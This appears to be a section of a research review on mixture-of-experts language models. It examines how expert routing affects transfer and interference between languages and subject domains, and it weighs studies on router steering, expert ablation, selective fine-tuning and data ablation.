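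The experts were not interchangeable, even though their inputs overlapped. The directions of the chosen experts always accounted for a token's hidden state better than those of an alternative set used equally often. At OLMoE's last layer, replacing the seven lower-ranked experts raised the loss by 0.085 nats more than replacing the top one did.

The researchers also trained three pairs of small models, with nearly equal total and active parameters within each pair. In every pair, the model that used two of eight narrow experts had a loss about 0.10 nats lower than the model that used one of four wide experts. Combining experts was useful even though their inputs overlapped. But the tests measured next-token prediction on mixed text, so they cannot show whether a second expert supplies a missing fact or performs another step of the computation.

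## How does routing affect transfer between domains and languages?

Transfer is a gain in one domain that comes from training or ability in another. If a model learns arithmetic mostly from English text and can then solve arithmetic problems in Swahili, it has transferred an ability between languages. Interference is a loss in one domain caused by training on another. Jacobs and colleagues proposed separate experts in 1991 to prevent interference, but keeping domains apart might also prevent transfer.

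### Two predictions

Suppose a model takes one small training step on domain A, with step size $\eta$. To a first approximation, its loss on domain B changes by

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\Big(g_A^{\text{shared}} \cdot g_B^{\text{shared}} + \sum_i g_A^{\,i} \cdot g_B^{\,i}\Big)$$

$g_A^{\,i}$ is the gradient of A's loss with respect to the parameters of expert $i$, and "shared" refers to the parts that every token uses, such as attention. The step also helps B if the dot product is positive and hurts B if it is negative. If B's tokens never use expert $i$, then $g_B^{\,i}$ is zero and that expert contributes nothing.

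Domains that use separate experts should have less transfer and less interference between them than domains that share experts. Neither effect should disappear completely, because all domains still use the model's shared parts.

Most of the evidence comes from comparing languages. Researchers can give a model the same text in many languages, which keeps the subject fixed while the language changes.

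### Languages share experts in the middle layers

*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* compares routing for the same passages in English and 12 other languages in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE and gpt-oss-20b. For each layer, the team averaged the routing probabilities over a passage's tokens. They then used Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much each translation's average differed from the English one, correcting for routing becoming more concentrated in deeper layers.

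Routing for other languages differed most from routing for English in the first and last layers and least in the middle layers. This pattern was clearest in Qwen3. In OLMoE, which was trained mostly on English text, the pattern appeared for French and Chinese but not for most other languages. The smaller difference in the middle layers fits Ye and colleagues' finding that paths through these layers group words with similar meanings from several languages.

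Models also did better in languages that they routed more like English. In OLMoE's middle layers, the correlation between divergence from English routing and scores on Belebele, a reading test based on the same passages, was between -0.95 and -0.80. In gpt-oss-20b it was weaker, between -0.60 and -0.40. In Bambara, where the models scored close to chance, routing stayed far from the English pattern at every depth.

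This correlation does not show that sharing experts causes transfer. A language with more training text would probably score better and also have hidden states closer to those for English. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick proved that similar hidden states get similar router scores, so similar routing may only reflect similarity that earlier layers produced.

Subjects had a weaker pattern in the opposite direction, with routing for medical and mathematical text differing most from routing for general English text in the middle layers. No expert passed the team's threshold for both a subject and languages other than English, which the team interprets as a clear separation between language and task. This is weaker evidence because few experts passed the threshold at all. In gpt-oss-20b, for example, random sets of the same sizes as the team's mathematics and multilingual sets would have no experts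 in common about 46% of the time. The result is more convincing because it held in all four models.

Whether texts share more important neurons by subject or by language depends on the model. In most of the models in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, the two groups of medical text had the greatest overlap in important neurons, but in OLMoE it was the two groups of Chinese text, which shared 61%.

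### Steering the router toward English experts

To test whether routing affects performance, *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* also describes an intervention. The team took the mathematics or medicine experts they had identified from English text and made the router favour them in the middle layers while the model answered questions in other languages. The milder version adds a multiple of the spread of the scores to expert $i$'s score:

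$$r_i' = r_i + \lambda\,s(r)$$

where $s(r)$ is the standard deviation of the token's router scores and $\lambda$ was usually 0.5. The stronger version raises the expert's score to the top, so that the router always chooses it.

| Model | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | Medicine, before | Medicine, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4% | 78.0% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5% | 58.9% | 57.8% | 58.8% |
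| gpt-oss-20b | 68.9% | 71.5% | 63.8% | 64.5% |

These are averages over ten languages for mathematics and 13 for medicine, excluding English. In English, the same steering slightly lowered the mathematics scores of all three models. This is evidence against a general improvement in mathematics, which should have raised English scores too, as in the boosting experiments in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*. However, English scores started higher and had less room to rise.

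The choice of experts therefore has a small causal effect on performance in languages other than English. Before steering, Qwen3 scored 95.2% on the English problems, almost 19 points above its average in the other languages, and steering closed less than two points of that gap. The effect also varied by language. In Swahili, gpt-oss-20b's score rose from 52.4% to 62.0%, while Qwen3's score in Thai fell from 84.8% to 80.4%. The team used different settings for different models and tasks, so some of the average gain may come from picking settings that happened to work.

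Steering worked only in the middle layers. Extending it slightly beyond them lowered scores, and activating multilingual experts in the early and late layers as well tended to cancel the gains.

### Removing language-specific experts

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, looked for experts that belong to one language in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They started with the experts that each language uses most. For each one, they computed language $\ell$'s share of its use:

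$$W_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{p_i^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell'} p_i^{(\ell')}}$$

$p_i^{(\ell)}$ is the fraction of tokens in language $\ell$ that go to expert $i$. If an expert processes 30% of Bengali tokens and 5% of tokens in each of nine other languages, these fractions sum to 0.75, and Bengali's share is 0.30/0.75, or 0.4. Chen and colleagues called an expert exclusive to a language when that language's share exceeded a threshold. Most exclusive experts were in the early and late layers.

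They then blocked each language's exclusive experts in one part of the model at a time and tested the model on school mathematics problems in that language.

| Language | No experts blocked | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 84.8% | 53.6% | 84.0% | 72.4% |
| Swahili | 54.8% | 6.8% | 48.0% | 20.4% |
| German | 88.8% | 85.6% | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| French | 86.4% | 87.2% | 86.4% | 88.0% |
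| English | 92.8% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.4% |
| Average of eight languages | 84.5% | 73.1% | 83.6% | 78.4% |

Blocking the model's early experts often made it misunderstand the question. With its late experts blocked, the model still solved 88% of the French problems, but the share of its answers that were in French fell from 88% to 3.6%. Writing in French therefore depended on experts that weren't needed to solve the problems, which is strong causal evidence that a model can share a skill across languages while using separate experts to write the answers in each language.

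Blocking one language's experts hardly affected other languages. Their average accuracy fell by 1.2 points when the blocked experts were in the early layers and by 0.3 points when they were in the middle or late layers. The early experts for Bengali and Swahili therefore nearly meet the definition of necessity, like the Arabic experts in Command A+.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the middle layers do not depend on language. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this because those layers have fewer exclusive experts, so blocking those experts removes less of the model. Blocking the experts that languages share in the middle layers would be a better test, since it should hurt performance in every language.

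They also found that Bengali and Swahili had more exclusive experts than languages with more training text, such as French and German. They suggest that languages with little text are poorly connected to the shared experts, but the choice of languages may also explain part of the difference. French, Spanish and German can share experts, so none of them dominates an expert's use, while Bengali and Swahili had no close relatives in the sample.

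When Chen and colleagues steered the middle layers toward shared experts associated with English, average accuracy on another set of mathematics problems rose from 80.8% to 82.7%. The scores hardly support their claim that related languages gained most. All the scores are multiples of 0.8 points, which suggests 125 problems per language. If so, Swahili gained nine problems, French and Spanish two each, and Bengali one. Japanese gained none, and neither did German, which is more closely related to English than any of the languages that improved.

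### Fine-tuning only the relevant experts

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a narrower task, directly tests for interference. Early results for sparse models were mixed. "ST-MoE: Designing Stable and Transferable Sparse Expert Models" (2022) compared a sparse model with a dense one that used about the same computation. On a task with 250 training examples, the sparse model learned the examples faster but did worse on new ones. On a task with more than 100,000 examples, it scored several points higher than the dense model. The paper concluded that sparse models overfit easily.

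The same team tried updating only part of the model. Updating everything except the expert layers worked about as well as updating all of it. Updating only the expert layers worked much worse, even though they held about 80% of the parameters. The team suspected this was because only one feed-forward layer in four contained experts, so training could change little of what happened to each token.

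In *Let the Expert Stick to His Last*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has many small experts in each layer, by updating only the experts relevant to the task. One version of their method ranks experts by their share of the task's routing choices, selects from the top until the selected experts account for 20% of those choices, and freezes the rest of the model. Depending on the task and layer, this meant training between 2 and 15 of a layer's 66 experts.

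They tested the method on mathematics, code, interpreting commands for home appliances, summarizing customer calls, predicting legal judgments and translating Cherokee. They compared it with updating every parameter and with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it.

| What they trained | Trained tasks | General tests | Mathematics and code after training on other tasks |
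|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.6 | 62.4 | 40.5 |
| Every parameter | 51.0 | 58.8 | 31.5 |
| LoRA | 44.9 | 59.1 | 28.1 |
| Relevant experts | 49.4 | 61.5 | 39.7 |

Training only the relevant experts achieved most of the gain on the new tasks and avoided most of the losses elsewhere. This fits the prediction that separation reduces interference, but the method also changes far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, and Wang, Chen and colleagues used a learning rate a third as high. Both differences would limit forgetting whichever experts they chose.

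Most of the gain on the trained tasks did not depend on which experts were trained. Training the same number of randomly chosen experts gave an average score of 46.6, a gain of 13 points compared with 15.8 for the selected experts. The main exception was Cherokee translation, where the score fell by 13.5 points with random experts. The paper reports this control only for the trained tasks, so it does not show whether random experts would have protected other abilities equally well.

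Comparing runs that train nearly the same number of parameters gives a better measure of interference. Training the relevant experts changed 1.4 billion parameters and left the general score at 61.5. Training the shared experts, attention and other common parts changed 1.3 billion and left it at 60.0, with a similar score on the trained tasks. Changing the common parts thus lowered the general score somewhat more, which is consistent with the equation. However, training only the shared experts, which have 450 million parameters, left the general score at 61.2, so changing parameters that every token uses need not cause much interference.

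None of these experiments showed much transfer to tasks outside the training data. Wang, Bhagia and Min retrained a subset of EMO's experts but did not report on such transfer.

### Combining experts trained on different fields

In *Self-MoE*, Kang, Karlinsky and colleagues (2024) measured transfer between fields more directly. They used Gemma-7B, a dense model, to generate 5,000 training examples in each of four fields, and trained a separate LoRA module for Gemma-7B on each field. They then froze the modules and trained a router to choose among them. Every token still passes through the whole original model, plus one module in each layer.

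| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 56.1 | 42.5 | 34.1 |
| Knowledge module alone | 64.0 | 41.7 | 40.5 | 28.0 |
| Reasoning module alone | 60.1 | 60.2 | 41.0 | 28.7 |
| Mathematics module alone | 59.3 | 58.9 | 50.0 | 36.0 |
| Code module alone | 57.2 | 57.2 | 46.0 | 37.2 |
| One module trained on all four fields | 62.6 | 57.6 | 53.5 | 36.0 |
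| Four modules with a router | 65.6 | 61.1 | 52.5 | 37.8 |

The single modules show both transfer and interference. Training on mathematics improved all four scores, and training on code raised the mathematics score by 3.5 points. Training on knowledge lowered the reasoning score by 14.4 points. The training data caused these effects, but they occurred in a dense model with one module attached, before any routing.

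With the router, the combined model beat each module in that module's own field. The margin was as large as 2.5 points in mathematics but only one problem out of 164 in code. The router often chose the reasoning module for questions in the other three fields, which may explain some of the gain. The original model averaged 47.8, while the combined model averaged 50.8 with modules chosen at random and 54.3 with the trained router, so nearly half of the improvement did not require matching tokens to modules.

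Combining experts can also help for reasons other than shared knowledge. In *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026), a mathematics expert did better at mathematics when combined with experts from other fields. On its own, its reasoning seemed intact, but it often failed to put its answer in the required format, which the other experts apparently supplied.

Kang and colleagues compared four separate modules, one per field, with a single module trained on all four fields, which comes close to testing the effect of separation. On seven tests outside the training data, the separate modules averaged 50.6, about the same as the original model's 50.4, while the single module averaged 47.7. Separation reduced interference, as predicted. The single module did one point better in mathematics, which might reflect transfer that separation prevented, but the difference is small.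 The four modules together have four times as many trainable parameters as the single module, so the comparison is not fully matched.

Kang and colleagues also trained the four modules and the router together without assigning a field to each module. This version averaged 50.5, almost four points less than the one with assigned fields. Both versions used training data from all four fields, so the difference cannot measure how much any field gained from another.

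Experts trained on separate domains may still depend on one another. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) describes a model built from five such experts. Its performance fell substantially when fewer than four were active, most of all in mathematics and code. The researchers think dividing the experts into smaller ones might let the model use fewer parameters at a time.

### Does mathematics or code help other subjects?

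The clearest way to measure transfer is to remove a domain from the training data. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, using mixture-of-experts models and a collection of about 10 trillion tokens. They removed either mathematics or code and used more of the remaining text to keep the amount of training the same. They counted only programs without explanations as code, so text that mixes code with ordinary language stayed in.

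Including code in the training data lowered mathematics scores by 14% on average. Scores fell by 23% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but hardly changed on GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues conclude that programs compete with mathematics for the training budget, and that earlier studies found a benefit because they also counted mixed text as code.

Because the training budget was fixed, removing code meant training on more mathematics. If code made up 20% of the text, every other domain would grow by a quarter. The result is useful for choosing training data, but it does not show that learning to program damages mathematical ability.

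They repeated the experiment with smaller mixture-of-experts models and with dense ones. The table averages seven mathematics tests that all four models took.

| Model | All data | Without code | Without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts per layer | 38.2 | 40.8 | 20.5 |
| 16 experts per layer | 34.7 | 35.6 | 18.9 |
| Dense, 5 billion parameters | 42.5 | 43.9 | 26.9 |
| Dense, 1 billion parameters | 24.1 | 25.4 | 11.3 |

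Removing code raised the average by about one to three points in every model. If routing kept code and mathematics apart, we might expect a smaller effect in the mixture-of-experts models, but the effect did not appear to be smaller. This comparison is rough because the models differ in size and the extra mathematics text would help all of them.

Transfer from mathematics to code was inconsistent. In the main experiment, including mathematics raised the score on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, by 37%. In the model with 32 experts, it raised the Codeforces score from 3.9 to 5.6 but lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 5.6 to 4.9. In the larger dense model, it lowered the Codeforces score from 5.9 to 1.2. Scores this low can change by a large percentage when a model solves only a few more problems. Training on mathematics improved coding performance much more in FlexOlmo's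 mathematics expert, but that expert was a complete feed-forward network in every layer of an otherwise dense model.

Zhao and colleagues also found that removing code from the training data changed how the model routed both programs and some mathematical text. They interpret this as evidence of a link between the two domains. However, they trained each model from scratch, so expert 5 in one model may have the same role as expert 12 in another. Some of the difference in routing may come from this change in numbering.

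*Routes of Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing domains within a model. In one dataset, the researchers found the ten experts most associated with a reasoning behaviour, such as checking earlier work or stating a conclusion. They then tried to detect the same behaviour in another dataset from how often the model chose those experts. A segment with the behaviour ranked above one without it 77% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The rate was 86% for checking earlier work but only 63% for carrying out a step. Ignoring the first five tokens of each segment lowered the average to 73%, so opening words such as "wait" do not fully explain the result.

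This suggests that some experts serve the same step of reasoning in several domains, so training in one domain could help in another. The evidence is only a correlation, because the researchers did not train those experts on one domain and test them on another. Other words common to a behaviour could also explain some of the correlation.

### The missing comparison

No study appears to have compared transfer in a modular model and an ordinary one that match in architecture, size and training data. Researchers could train EMO and its ordinary counterpart further on code, then measure how much each improved or declined in mathematics and other subjects. If the two predictions are right, EMO's scores in those subjects should rise or fall less than its counterpart's. Repeating the experiment with attention and the shared expert frozen would show how much of the transfer passes through the routed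 experts.
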